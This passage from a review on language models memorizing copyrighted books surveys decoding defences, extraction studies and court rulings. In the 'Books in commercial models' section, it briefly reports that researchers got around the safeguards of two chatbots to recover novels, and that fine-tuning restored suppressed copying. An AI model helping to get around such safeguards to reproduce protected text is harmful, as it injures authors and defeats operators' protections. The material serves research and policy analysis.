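He and colleagues tested Anchored Decoding in the same comparison as MemFree and R-CAD, with 16 novels and six pairs of models. The safe models were Comma, with 7 billion parameters, and TinyComma, with 1.8 billion. The two models in a pair must normally divide text into the same tokens, and Comma's tokens differ from those of Llama and other popular models, so the researchers trained TinyComma to use Llama 3.1's tokens. For the other five pairs, they used a version of Anchored Decoding that predicts one byte (roughly one English letter) at a time.

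According to the paper's summary, the method closes "up to 75%" of the gap in copying between the risky model and the safe one. However, the main comparison includes only settings that closed at least 75 per cent of the gap. The table shows the best results among those settings. The first number is the share of correct claims in biographies of real people, and the second is a fluency score out of five for continuations of the novels.

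| Risky model | Safe model | Safe model alone | CP-Fuse | TokenSwap | Anchored Decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | TinyComma | 9%, 3.0 | 20%, 3.2 | 44%, 3.8 | 53%, 4.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Comma | 16%, 4.1 | 23%, 3.8 | 49%, 3.9 | 52%, 4.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | TinyComma | 9%, 3.0 | 18%, 3.3 | 37%, 3.8 | 48%, 4.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | Comma | 16%, 4.1 | 25%, 4.0 | 42%, 4.0 | 49%, 4.3 |
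| Llama 4 Scout | TinyComma | 9%, 3.0 | 27%, 4.0 | 47%, 3.8 | 56%, 4.4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Comma | 16%, 4.1 | 37%, 4.3 | Below 75% | 56%, 4.5 |

Anchored Decoding had the best scores in all six pairs. Its main advantage over the safe model is factual knowledge. Comma alone writes nearly as fluently, but only 16 per cent of its biographical claims were correct.

He and colleagues expect a stronger safe model to reduce the loss of quality. In this table, replacing TinyComma with Comma raised fluency slightly but changed factual accuracy by at most one percentage point. The comparison is slightly uneven because each safe model also sets the 100 per cent mark for its own pairs.

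A small safe model adds little time or computation. With Llama 3.1 70B and TinyComma, generation took about 1.1 times as long as with Llama alone, although the second model added only 2.6 per cent to the computation. CP-Fuse and TokenSwap took 1.3 times as long. These figures apply to the version that works on tokens, and the byte version takes about four times as many steps for the same text.

Even at 75 per cent, up to a quarter of the extra copying remains. The method also can't distinguish a memorized sentence from a rare fact, such as a correct date in an obscure person's life. Both can use up the budget, because in each case the risky model gives a high probability to words that the safe model rates as unlikely. The two models' predictions still differed more, on average, on prompts from novels than on prompts for biographies or new stories, so the difference is a useful warning sign.

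### What CP-Fuse and TokenSwap assume

The two rival methods in the table also combine a pair of models, but under different assumptions. CP-Fuse assumes that the models are about equally capable and that no protected work was in the training data of both. At each token it looks for probabilities that are not too far from either model's, so that a passage memorized by only one model is not reproduced. This follows the split-data idea of Vyas and colleagues and needs no clean training data, but few developers have two such models, and CP-Fuse has no setting for how much risk to accept. TokenSwap assumes only that a small model memorizes less than a large one. It takes the probabilities of common words, such as "the" and "of", from the small model and the rest from the large one. It is easy to apply, but someone has to write the word list for each language, and a small model may also have memorized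 a very famous passage. Anchored Decoding needs a safe model whose training data really are clean. He and colleagues ran all three methods with the same risky and safe models. This setup suits their own method, Anchored Decoding, best and probably puts CP-Fuse at a disadvantage, because CP-Fuse was not designed for models of such unequal ability.

### Is near access-freeness the same as copyright safety?

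Near access-freeness is based on the legal idea of access. If a model behaves almost as though it had never seen a work, it can hardly be copying it. In *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation*, Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann reject this as a defence, because a defendant who copied a work from the plaintiff can't escape liability by showing that they would otherwise have copied it from somewhere else.

In *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, the computer scientist Aloni Cohen also argues that if the output is substantially similar to a work in the training data, the defendant had access to that work through the model, regardless of what a safe model would have done. On this view, near access-freeness is useful because it makes similar outputs less likely, but it doesn't excuse one that occurs. Vyas and colleagues leave open how far courts would accept their approach, and He and colleagues say that their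 guarantee does not certify that an output is lawful.

In *Can Copyright be Reduced to Privacy?*, Elkin-Koren, Hacohen and colleagues (2023) object more broadly that methods of this kind are both too strict and too lenient, because they limit a work's influence on the output, while copyright law concerns what the output takes from the work.

The methods are too strict because the law lets new works draw heavily on old ones. In *Nash v. CBS*, a television network could use an author's theory about the gangster John Dillinger and the evidence for it, because the court treated both as facts. In *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose*, the rap group 2 Live Crew could borrow from Roy Orbison's "Oh, Pretty Woman" for a parody, which a model can't write if it behaves as though it had not been trained on the song.

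Choosing a more permissive safe model does not easily solve this. Suppose the safe model for Orbison's song is trained on the song and can write lawful parodies of it. The safe model for an unrelated novel may not have been trained on the song, and would then almost never write such a parody. A near access-free model has to stay close to both safe models, so it can't write the parody often either. Elkin-Koren and colleagues show that this problem arises whenever the safe models differ in what they have learned from protected works.

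The methods are too lenient because an author's expression can reach a model through someone else's work. Elkin-Koren and colleagues give the example of Lynn Goldsmith's photograph of the singer Prince, from which Andy Warhol made 16 portraits. A model trained on the portraits but not on the photograph could still copy what was original in the photograph. Any guarantee that relied on treating this model as "safe" for the photograph would therefore fail.

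Vyas and colleagues anticipate part of this problem. They suggest grouping works that may share protected content, for example by author, and removing each group together from the safe model's training data. Cohen accepts both criticisms but considers excessive leniency a more serious fault than excessive strictness. No formula can match copyright law, so a designer has to choose which way to err. A rule that is too strict blocks some lawful text but can be improved, while one that is too lenient fails to prevent infringement.

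For Anchored Decoding, the second problem depends on the safe model's training data. If the safe model has memorized a passage that an openly licensed web page quotes from a novel, the risky model can reproduce that passage while barely diverging from the safe model. He and colleagues acknowledge this, and found that their safe models copied little from the 16 novels.

### A near access-free model that copies word for word

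Cohen also proved that a model can satisfy the definition of near access-freeness and still reproduce its training data exactly. In one proof, which uses the split-data method, a strange training procedure builds a lookup table. The model then outputs a work when a prompt describes the work's ideas without using any of the author's wording.

Suppose the first model has the work in its half of the data and outputs it with a probability of 1. The second model, whose half does not contain the work, spreads its probability over many outputs and gives this one a millionth. The lower of the two probabilities is a millionth for the work and zero for everything else, so after rescaling, the combined model outputs the work every time. The guarantee still holds, but for this prompt k is about 20 bits, and a millionth multiplied by 2²⁰ is about 1. Because k can vary from prompt to prompt, the guarantee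 may not prevent copying on the prompts where a limit matters most.

A fixed limit prevents this but fails in another way, because it applies to each output separately. Suppose the safe model answers every prompt with a random 0 or 1, while the real model answers the prompt "5" with the fifth binary digit of its training data, and likewise for other numbers. The real model gives the correct digit a probability of 1 and the safe model gives it 1/2. The difference is one bit for each prompt, but a user who asks for every digit in turn obtains the entire training set.

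No developer would build such models on purpose, and Cohen says near access-freeness may still be useful in many ordinary settings. But the second proof points to a gap in Anchored Decoding, which starts a new budget with every request. A user who asks for a novel in hundreds of short pieces gets hundreds of budgets. Prefix debt helps if each prompt contains a memorized passage, but there is no limit on the total across requests.

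Cohen describes an experiment in which Li, Shen and Kawaguchi attacked an image generator protected by a variant of the redrawing method. When the prompt was the caption of a protected picture, 0.4 per cent of outputs infringed. Repeating the request and keeping the closest result raised the attackers' success rate to 13.6 per cent, and specially constructed prompts raised it to 77.4 per cent. The variant set its threshold differently from the original method, so the result is strong evidence against the original but not a direct test of it.

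### Protecting a careful user

Cohen proposes a different guarantee that covers everything a user does with a model instead of a single output. It is named after clean-room design, in which engineers receive a description of what a product does but never see the product, so nothing they build can be a copy of it.

The definition compares the real world with an imaginary one in which the model had no access to a given work. If a user's probability of copying is at most β in the imaginary world, their probability of copying any protected work in the real world must be at most κ. A user who pastes in a novel and asks for it back would copy in both worlds, so the definition does not protect them. A careful user is protected over any number of prompts, including prompts that mention a work's ideas. The definition also rules out models like the lookup table.

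Cohen proves that differentially private training, which limits how much a model can learn from any one document, can provide this guarantee. The training data must be "golden", which means that no more than one document draws on any given protected work. Licensing the documents isn't enough, because two licensed adaptations of the same novel would break the rule. The condition addresses the Warhol example because a golden dataset could contain the photograph or one of the portraits, but not both.

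The limit is:

κ = (e^ε × N + 1) × β + N × δ

Here ε and δ describe the strength of the privacy guarantee, which is stronger when they are smaller, and N is the number of protected works the data draw on. With ε = 5, δ = 0 and N = 200,000, the real-world risk of copying can be about 30 million times β. Someone writing a wedding toast might accept a one-in-ten risk, which would require a β of about 3 × 10⁻⁹. A novelist who wanted a one-in-a-billion risk would need about 3 × 10⁻¹⁷. The paper gives less strict targets, 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻¹⁵, but these seem to leave out the factor e^ε, which is about 148.

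Cohen guesses that a conscientious person could achieve a β between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁹, so the formula barely covers the toast example and does not cover the novelist example. The factor N overstates the risk, because a user who writes about one subject is unlikely to copy works about very different ones. Cohen still describes the result as mostly theoretical, and considers it hopeless to build a golden dataset large enough to train a general language model from scratch. Collections of tens of thousands of documents, which might be enough to adapt an existing model to a new task, seem expensive but feasible.

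Nobody can measure β, not even the user, so Cohen suggests basing compensation on how often the copied work appeared in the training data, which experts can check. The model's provider would pay for an infringing output if the work appeared too often.

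## Protected text that remains in trained weights (2021–2026)

MemFree, BloomScrub and Anchored Decoding change a model's outputs but not its weights. A company that runs a model on its own computers can filter every response this way, but once it publishes the weights, anyone can download them and run the model without the filter. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) report in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* that people downloaded Llama 3.1 70B about 105,000 times from the model-sharing site Hugging Face in May 2025.

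SILO keeps protected text out of a model's weights only if the model is trained without that text from the start. An operator can also attach a datastore to a model that has already trained on copyrighted books, as Min and colleagues did with Pythia. Deleting a book from the datastore then does not change what the weights learned from it. Unlearning is meant to remove that learned information, but the versions that Wei and colleagues tested caused the model to lose much of its other knowledge.

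### Measuring how much of a book a model has memorized

Cooper and colleagues tested 14 open-weight models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that several developers used for training. They picked half at random. The other half included popular titles, obscure ones, and works by authors who were suing Meta.

The researchers moved through each book ten characters at a time. At each position they took 100 tokens, gave the model the first 50, and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50 exactly. They didn't need to generate any text, because this is the product of the probabilities the model gives to each correct token. They counted a passage as extracted if the result was at least 0.1 per cent. This standard is demanding because the 50 tokens need an average probability of about 87 per cent. A book's coverage is the share of its characters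 that fall within at least one extracted passage.

Most of the models memorized little of most books. Even Llama 3.1 70B, which memorized the most, could reproduce only about 0.6 per cent of passages drawn at random from Books3. But its coverage was about 96 per cent for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, and it had memorized essentially all of George Orwell's *1984*. The table shows coverage at stricter cutoffs for three models trained on Books3. *Sandman Slim* is a novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued Meta.

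| Model | *Harry Potter*, at least 1% | *Harry Potter*, at least 10% | *Harry Potter*, at least 50% | *Sandman Slim*, at least 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% | 0.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% | 0.3% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.3% |

Each test started from a fresh excerpt of the original, so high coverage doesn't mean that a user could get the whole book. For *Harry Potter*, though, Llama 3.1 70B generated a nearly exact copy of the whole book from the first few words of the first chapter, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1. The researchers describe this as an extreme case.

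They also checked that the method doesn't count good guesses as memorization. In four books published after Llama 3.1's training ended, the method identified only copyright notices and popular quotations as memorized.

### Memorized text that rarely comes out

The cutoff of one in a thousand leaves out a lot of memorized text. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues set a lower cutoff by comparing each book with text the model had not seen, as they did for Wikipedia. They used a newer book by the same author, such as *Sunrise on the Reaping* for *The Hunger Games*. After removing quotations from older works, such as Poe's "The Raven", they used the newer book's most probable passage to measure how well the model can guess that author's unseen prose.

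For Llama 3.1 70B, the most probable passages in the unseen comparison books had probabilities between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹. A passage in an older book counts as memorized if its probability is higher than that of any passage in its comparison book. By this standard, the model had memorized 68.5 per cent of *The Da Vinci Code*, 53.3 per cent of *The Hunger Games*, and 31.3 per cent of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. Because each cutoff depends on a single comparison book, the method does not guarantee an error rate. But when the researchers raised the cutoffs 100,000-fold, the figures fell only to 55.6, 46.4 and 28.4 per cent.

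Very little of this text would appear in ordinary use. Only 12.3 per cent of *The Da Vinci Code* lies in passages that the model would almost certainly reproduce exactly within 100,000 attempts. A passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ would take about 3 × 10²¹ attempts. At a thousand attempts per second, that is nearly seven times the age of the universe.

These figures depend on the prompt, so they are not fixed properties of the weights. Llama 3.1 70B had a coverage of about 12.5 per cent for Toni Morrison's *Beloved* with 50-token prompts and nearly 80 per cent with 800-token prompts.

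Counting only exact matches also misses more copying in larger models. By counting near-copies, Cooper and colleagues found 1,606 passages of *The Great Gatsby* in the largest Llama 2 model that exact matching had missed, compared with 76 in the 7-billion-parameter version.

### Books in commercial models

Commercial chatbots refuse some requests and filter their output, unlike the open models in these tests. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four of these chatbots in August and September 2025. They tried to recover 13 books, 11 of them in copyright, by giving each model a short opening from a book and repeatedly asking it to continue. Two models complied, and the researchers had to get around the safeguards of the other two. They counted only near-verbatim passages of at least 100 words that appeared in the same order as in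 the book.

They recovered 95.8 per cent of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8 per cent from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3 per cent from Grok 3 and 4.0 per cent from GPT-4.1. They also recovered nearly all of *1984* from Claude. Most other attempts on copyrighted books recovered 10 per cent or less of the text. They recovered none of a novel published in July 2025, after all four models had been trained.

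Ahmed and colleagues warn against using these figures to rank the models, because they used different settings for each and mostly report the best run. The low figure for GPT-4.1 is also weak evidence of how much of the novel remains in its weights, since the model refused to continue after the first chapter. By then it had produced about 3,200 words of the novel.

Some outputs copied a book's content without quoting its text. GPT-4.1 produced no passage that counted as a quotation from *A Game of Thrones*, but it wrote its own version of the opening scene with the same characters and events, which a filter for exact matches would not have blocked.

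A refusal suppresses an output without removing the memorized text from the model's weights. Meta published Llama 3.1 405B both with and without instruction tuning, so researchers can compare the two versions. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) found that the version without instruction tuning readily reproduced books, while the tuned version hardly did. They also found that further training brought most of the copying back.

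Their best-known claim is that further training made three commercial models reproduce up to 85–90 per cent of some books. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, rejects that figure because it includes any five-word match, pooled over 100 outputs for each excerpt, whereas researchers usually require about 37 words in a row. The prompts may also have supplied some of the matching words. In 24 of the 243 tests, reported coverage was 20–51 per cent even though no single output matched its excerpt for more than 20 words. Cooper accepts the longest matches, of up to about 460 words, as genuine.

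*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* includes a breakdown that supports much of this criticism. In the larger set of tests, coverage averaged 48.5 per cent, but only 5.6 per cent of the covered words, or less than 3 per cent of an average book, were in runs of 50 words or more. For Neil Gaiman's *Coraline*, however, such runs covered 68.9 per cent of the text. The headline figure is a poor measure of memorization, but the models seem to have memorized a few books very thoroughly.

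### Why the results vary so much

Larger models generally memorize more, but size explains only part of the variation. Llama 3.1 70B had a coverage of 49.1 per cent for Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist*, while two models of similar size, DeepSeek V1 67B and Qwen 2.5 72B, had 3.9 and 5.8 per cent. Newer Llama models also tend to memorize more than older ones of similar size. Cooper and colleagues attribute such differences to developers' training choices, such as whether to remove duplicates, but nobody fully understands why models memorize some texts and not others.

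The most thoroughly memorized books are often very popular, and their best-known passages also appear on websites and in other documents. The seven largest models in the study had all memorized the same two parts of *Beloved*, which contain famous quotations. Microsoft's Phi 4, which was not trained on whole copyrighted books, could still reproduce four short stretches of *We Were Eight Years in Power*. These included quotations from the King James Bible and from a 2004 speech by Barack Obama, which Phi 4 had probably learned from other sources.

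### Deleting a text and training again

Language models can complete sequences that were deleted from their training data. Liu and colleagues deleted sequences and trained new models from scratch, which should be the surest way to make a model forget a text. The new models still completed up to about 40 per cent of the deleted sequences, or about 1 per cent under a stricter deletion rule. The models had between 350 million and 2.8 billion parameters and trained on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages. To find the sequences to delete, the researchers gave each original model the first 25 tokens of every training document and checked whether it produced the next 25 exactly. The model with 1.6 billion parameters did so for 151,598 documents.

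Deleting exact copies of the sequences removed 0.05 per cent of the data. A stricter rule, which deleted any stretch of text that shared five or more tokens in a row with one of the sequences, removed about 31 per cent.

Most of the published examples are web-page templates. On a genealogy site, one page has a question about where "the Irish McSweeney family" came from, and another has the same question about "the English Ragsdale family". If a developer deletes one of these pages, the model can still learn its wording from the others. The researchers found near-duplicates in the remaining data for every surviving sequence they looked up. Under the stricter rule, most of the surviving sequences were simple patterns.

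They found no case in which a model produced a distinctive passage without having been trained on something close to it. The 40 per cent figure therefore does not measure the chance that a model will recite a novel missing from its training data. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the exact deletion with 1,000 sequences and a billion-parameter model, and also notes that many of the memorized texts were software licences and other boilerplate.

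### Learning a text from altered copies

Liu and colleagues also tried to teach models a text without showing them any long passage from it. They chose short texts that were too recent for the models to have seen, including part of a *New York Times* article about the sprinter Noah Lyles. They made up to 2,000 altered copies of each text and briefly trained existing models on these copies.

For example, one altered copy of "the cat sat on the mat" might read "the cat blue on the mat" and another "the cat sat seven the mat". Neither shares a four-word sequence with the original, but together they contain every word in its original position. Over many copies, the random words vary while the correct ones recur, so the model learns the original sentence.

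Replacing tokens in this way worked very well. Even a model with half a billion parameters learned a text from copies in which about half the tokens were random. Randomly changing the case of letters usually worked too, because it changes how the text divides into tokens. Showing a model separate 25-token pieces mostly failed. Larger models generally did better with the same altered copies.

### "We never trained on it"

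A model could learn a book's text from another edition, a scan with errors, or hundreds of quotations, even if its developer finds no exact match in the training data and truthfully says the book is not there. An n-gram search can easily miss such sources if n is large, and it flags ordinary phrases if n is small.

An author who gets a model to output their text may not have proved that the model memorized it, either. Cooper and colleagues searched for and found a prompt that made Llama 2 produce a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky. The same kind of search also worked for a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, which Llama 2 could not have memorized because it was trained long before then.

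A long, distinctive passage produced from an ordinary prompt is much stronger evidence that a model trained on the text. Cooper and colleagues argue that such an output shows the model did, and they criticize Liu and colleagues for treating near-duplicates as different texts. Much of this dispute is about the word "member", which researchers use for a text in the training data. Liu and colleagues count a text as a member if it shares an n-gram with the data, while Cooper and colleagues also count it if the data contain a version within a few edits. Both groups agree that models learn from near-copies.

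Even a long match doesn't show where the model learned the passage. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* searched two web collections totalling more than eight trillion tokens. About 90 per cent of the recovered passages longer than 150 words were in neither, while 80 of the 81 books were in Books3 or LibGen, another pirate library. This suggests that the models had trained on complete books, but the search required exact matches, so it could have missed near-copies on the web.

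SILO's separation of low-risk from high-risk text can have the same problem, because permissively licensed text can quote a novel that is otherwise only in the datastore. The results for Phi 4 suggest that the leak would usually be small and limited to famous passages, unless the permissively licensed text includes a mislabelled copy of the book. To check, a developer would have to search the training set for near-matches as well as the exact text.

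### Reducing memorization during training

Deduplication, goldfish loss and differential privacy reduce how much a model memorizes during training, so they can't help models that are already trained.

Deduplication removes repeated text from the training data. It is the simplest remedy, but it works less well on a passage that appears in thousands of otherwise different documents. It also conflicts with repeating sources to get more training out of a small corpus of permissively licensed text, as Kandpal and colleagues did.

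Goldfish loss leaves some tokens, such as every fourth one, out of the training target. The model still processes the whole passage but isn't trained to predict those tokens, so it is likely to get some wrong when it later starts to reproduce the passage. Unlike MemFree, this works even if someone downloads the weights and runs them without a filter. However, skipping every fourth token means that a quarter of the tokens no longer train the model to predict what comes next. The model may also return to the passage after a wrong token, which would produce a near-copy.

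The altered-copy experiment points to another weakness. If the training data contain several versions of a passage that each leave out different tokens, the model can learn one version's missing tokens from the others. Liu and colleagues present their result as a counterexample to goldfish loss, although they replaced tokens in the text instead of skipping them in training.

Unlike the other two, differential privacy gives a mathematical guarantee, but the noise it adds makes the model less accurate, and training usually takes more computation. The guarantee covers one document at a time, so a novel quoted in many documents would get far less protection than a letter that appears only once. If one document can change the probability of an output by a factor of at most e^0.1, or about 1.1, then 100 documents that quote the same passage can change it by a factor of up to e^10, or about 22,000.

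## Courts and regulators on training, retrieval and output filters (2022–2026)

As of November 2026, US courts had not settled whether developers may train AI on copyrighted work without permission (Williams 2026, *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*). Copyright owners filed eight new AI lawsuits that month (Harfield 2026, *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026*). The existing rulings give some idea of how much a filter, a datastore or a memorized passage matters in law. Filters have helped developers, but the courts did not treat one as a complete defence in any of these rulings.

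### Two California rulings on books that users could not read

In June 2025, two federal judges in California ruled two days apart that training language models on the plaintiffs' books was fair use. Both relied on the fact that users could not get the books out of the models.

Three authors sued Anthropic, the developer of Claude, in *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC*, which Judge William Alsup of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California decided in 2025. Alsup assumed, as the plaintiffs argued, that Anthropic's models had memorized their books almost word for word. But Anthropic used software to filter both prompts and responses, and the plaintiffs did not allege that any infringing text had reached users. Alsup compared this software to the limits in Google Books, which shows only short snippets so that people can't use the search tool to read whole books.

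The lack of infringing output helped Anthropic on three of the four fair use factors. It supported Judge Alsup's view that training had a different purpose from the books. It also helped on the amount taken, because Anthropic had made none of the copied text available to the public, and on market harm, because no output would replace a sale.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge Alsup relied on what the plaintiffs had alleged rather than testing the filter, and wrote that infringing outputs would make it a different case. The law firm Wiggin points out that the ruling also did not address the model's output before filtering. Within three months of the ruling, Ahmed and colleagues had got around the safeguards of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and recovered nearly all of a Harry Potter novel.

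Alsup also left open whether a developer may copy books to build the filter. A Bloom filter holds no readable text, but building one requires copying the books, and R-CAD has to store the protected passages. Alsup judged each use of a copy separately, so an operator might have to justify these copies too.

In *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025), the second case from the same court, thirteen authors sued Meta over its Llama models. Meta had trained the models further so that they would not repeat copyrighted text. Meta's expert used prompts designed to bring out memorized passages and never got more than 50 tokens from the authors' books. The authors' expert got 50 tokens in 60 per cent of tests, using the Llama model most prone to copying.

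Judge Vince Chhabria concluded that such short outputs did not threaten the market for the books. He noted that Google had won the Google Books case even though users could see up to 16 per cent of a book in scattered snippets. He also quoted the court's warning in that case that a continuous block of the same size would raise a very different question.

Limiting exact runs doesn't ensure that outputs are as harmless as those Chhabria considered. If a model with MemFree produced near-copies of whole pages, a judge who knew only the length of each model's longest exact run might still think it safer than Llama.

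Chhabria's finding also covers only those thirteen authors' books. Cooper and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce nearly all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, so a different plaintiff might have had much stronger evidence.

Chhabria described three ways training could harm the market for a book. The model might output the book or something very similar, the author might lose licence fees for training, or the model might flood the market with competing books. An output filter can address only the first of these harms. Both judges rejected the second because they did not think authors were entitled to control the market for training licences.

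Judges Alsup and Chhabria disagreed about whether authors are harmed when a model trained on their books helps produce competing works. Alsup compared this argument to complaining that schoolchildren who learn to write well will produce competing works. Chhabria called that comparison "inapt" and wrote that training without permission would be illegal in many circumstances. The authors suing Meta lost because they had offered no evidence that Llama's outputs would dilute the market for their books. If another court accepts the dilution theory, a developer could lose even if its filter blocked all copied text.

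### A search tool that never showed the copied text

ROSS Intelligence built a legal search tool using material derived from Westlaw's headnotes, short summaries of points of law. The tool showed users court opinions, not headnotes. According to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence*, ROSS's appeal asked whether fair use protects the internal use of headnotes to train a tool that "produced only non-infringing outputs".

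On September 29, 2026, the Third Circuit ruled against ROSS. It was the first US appeals court to address whether AI training can be fair use, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*.

The trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, had already found that the amount taken favoured ROSS, because its output never showed the headnotes to the public. But he gave more weight to ROSS's aim of competing with Westlaw and to the harm to Westlaw's market, including a potential market for AI training data (Ballard Spahr, 2025). Alsup and Chhabria refused to count lost training fees as market harm.

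The Third Circuit called the dispute an "ordinary copyright case" about a competing research platform, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Calls Westlaw AI Fight 'Ordinary Copyright Case'*. It also stressed that the case did not involve generative AI. Bibas had also distinguished ROSS's tool from generative AI, and Alsup relied on that distinction in *Bartz*: ROSS's tool found existing opinions in response to a query, as Westlaw does, whereas Claude writes new text.

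Lawyers expect litigants in the generative AI cases to test the Third Circuit's reasoning from *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* almost immediately, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. Madigan (2026) sides with copyright owners in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, but Authors Alliance calls the decision a disservice to fair use in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026).

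The distinction helps developers of general writing models more than developers of retrieval systems. A system that answers questions about the news by looking up articles resembles ROSS's product more than an email-drafting model does, and it may compete directly with the publishers whose articles it uses.

### Safeguards that developers agree to maintain

Music publishers sued Anthropic in 2023 over song lyrics, in *Concord v. Anthropic*. In January 2025 the court approved an agreement in which Anthropic promised to keep Claude's existing measures against reproducing lyrics and to apply similar ones to new models. Anthropic may change the measures as long as they do not become materially less effective, and it must investigate any failure the publishers report.

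The agreement doesn't require a particular method or set a maximum length for a quotation. It also left the dispute over training open. In March 2025, the court refused the publishers' request for an order against training future models on their lyrics.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, includes a broader commitment. Developers can sign the code to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under its copyright chapter, they commit to using "appropriate and proportionate" technical safeguards to prevent their models from reproducing protected training content in an infringing way. They also commit to prohibiting infringing uses in their terms or, for open-source models, warning users about such uses in the documentation. The commitment applies whether the developer uses the model in its own product or supplies it to another company.

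The code sets no test for whether a safeguard works. An exact-match filter might be enough for a small developer, but the commitment covers infringing reproduction, which includes near-copies, so a developer that reported only exact matches would leave out part of what the code covers. Under the chapter, developers are also expected to provide a contact point for complaints, but they don't have to remove a work from a trained model.

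The US Copyright Office took a similar view of safeguards in the pre-publication version of its report on generative AI training, released in May 2025. It wrote that the amount of text copied for training may count less against a developer that effectively limits what the model can output. Under this approach, a filter that misses most near-copies should help less than one that catches them, even if both block every exact copy.

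### Near-identical code and retold stories

The difference between an exact copy and a near-copy can decide US claims over the removal of copyright management information, such as an author's name or licence terms, which the Digital Millennium Copyright Act restricts. In November 2022, programmers sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI, alleging among other things that Copilot reproduced their code without this information.

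Judge Jon Tigar dismissed that claim in 2024 because the programmers had not adequately alleged that Copilot produced identical copies of their code. Courts disagree about whether the law requires identical copies, and he allowed the programmers to take the question to the Ninth Circuit before the rest of the case was over.

If Tigar's reading is right, a filter that turns exact copies into near-copies could protect a developer from this claim, though not from an ordinary infringement claim.

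The authors who sued Meta also argued that it had removed copyright notices from their books to make Llama less likely to output the notices and so reveal its sources. In a second order in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025), Judge Chhabria rejected the claim because he had already found the training to be fair use, so there was no infringement to conceal.

Courts have also begun to consider non-literal copying. In October 2025, Judge Sidney Stein in New York refused to dismiss authors' claims over ChatGPT's outputs. One output was a detailed summary of George R. R. Martin's *A Game of Thrones*. Stein found that a jury could consider it substantially similar to the novel because it conveyed the plot, characters and themes, but he did not decide whether it was fair use. An n-gram filter probably would not have blocked the summary.

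### Whether a trained model contains a copy

Even a perfect output filter leaves memorized text in a model's weights. In November 2025, courts in Munich and London, ruling a week apart, reached opposite conclusions on whether a trained model can itself be an infringing copy.

In the Munich case, GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs, which ChatGPT had reproduced in response to simple prompts. The Munich Regional Court held that the models contained copies of the lyrics, even though the weights stored them only as probabilities. German law allows copying for text and data mining, but the court held that this exception does not cover memorized lyrics, because storing them goes beyond analysing them. It also held OpenAI, not the user, responsible for the outputs. The judgment was open to appeal.

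Getty Images sued Stability AI in London over the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its claim about training because it lacked evidence that the training had taken place in Britain. It also dropped its claim about outputs, partly because Stability had blocked the prompts that produced them. The court still had to decide whether the model was an "infringing copy" under British law.

In Getty Images v Stability AI, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith held that the Stable Diffusion model was not an infringing copy, because its weights did not store Getty's images and never had. She accepted that something intangible, such as a set of weights, could in principle be an infringing copy. In December 2025 she gave Getty permission to appeal on this issue.

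The two courts had different evidence. GEMA showed that ChatGPT could reproduce the lyrics, while the London court based its judgment on a finding that the model held no copies of the images. A British court might therefore reach a different result for a language model that can reproduce a whole novel. The US Copyright Office also considers memorization relevant, taking the view that weights may infringe if the model has memorized substantial protected expression from a work.

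None of them said how likely a model must be to output a passage before its weights contain a copy of it. The question was easy to avoid in the GEMA case, because simple prompts produced the lyrics. It would be harder to avoid for the passages that Cooper and colleagues count as memorized even though Llama would almost never output them.

In the United States, a copy of a work in a model's weights may still be lawful. Judge Alsup assumed that Anthropic's models contained compressed copies of the books, and held that any copies reasonably required for training shared the transformative purpose of training. Germany has no general fair use defence, so OpenAI had to rely on specific exceptions.

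Under the Munich court's rule, a developer would have to prevent the model from memorizing protected text, because filtering the output is not enough. This favours SILO's approach to training over MemFree or BloomScrub.

### Lawsuits over retrieval

Retrieval systems make their own copies of texts, so a ruling that allows training does not settle whether those copies are lawful. The *New York Post* and Dow Jones, which publishes the *Wall Street Journal*, sued the search company Perplexity in October 2024. They object to Perplexity copying their articles into its search index and to answers that repeat or replace the articles. Perplexity has argued publicly that nobody owns facts. In August 2025, a New York judge refused to dismiss the case or move it to California, but that decision concerned only where the case should be heard.

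Publishers sued Cohere, a Canadian AI company, alleging that its system copied news articles word for word and gave users detailed summaries that replaced them. Cohere argued that the summaries used only facts. In November 2025, Judge Colleen McMahon let the claim over the summaries proceed because the publishers had plausibly alleged that some of them also took the articles' expression, including their structure. She was deciding only whether the case could continue, but her ruling suggests that an operator can't rely on paraphrase alone to make retrieval legally safe.

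In its 2023 complaint against OpenAI and Microsoft, the *New York Times* objected to language models memorizing its articles and to search products retrieving current ones. The complaint included 100 examples of GPT-4 reproducing the newspaper's journalism. OpenAI called such copying a rare bug and said the newspaper had used manipulative prompts.

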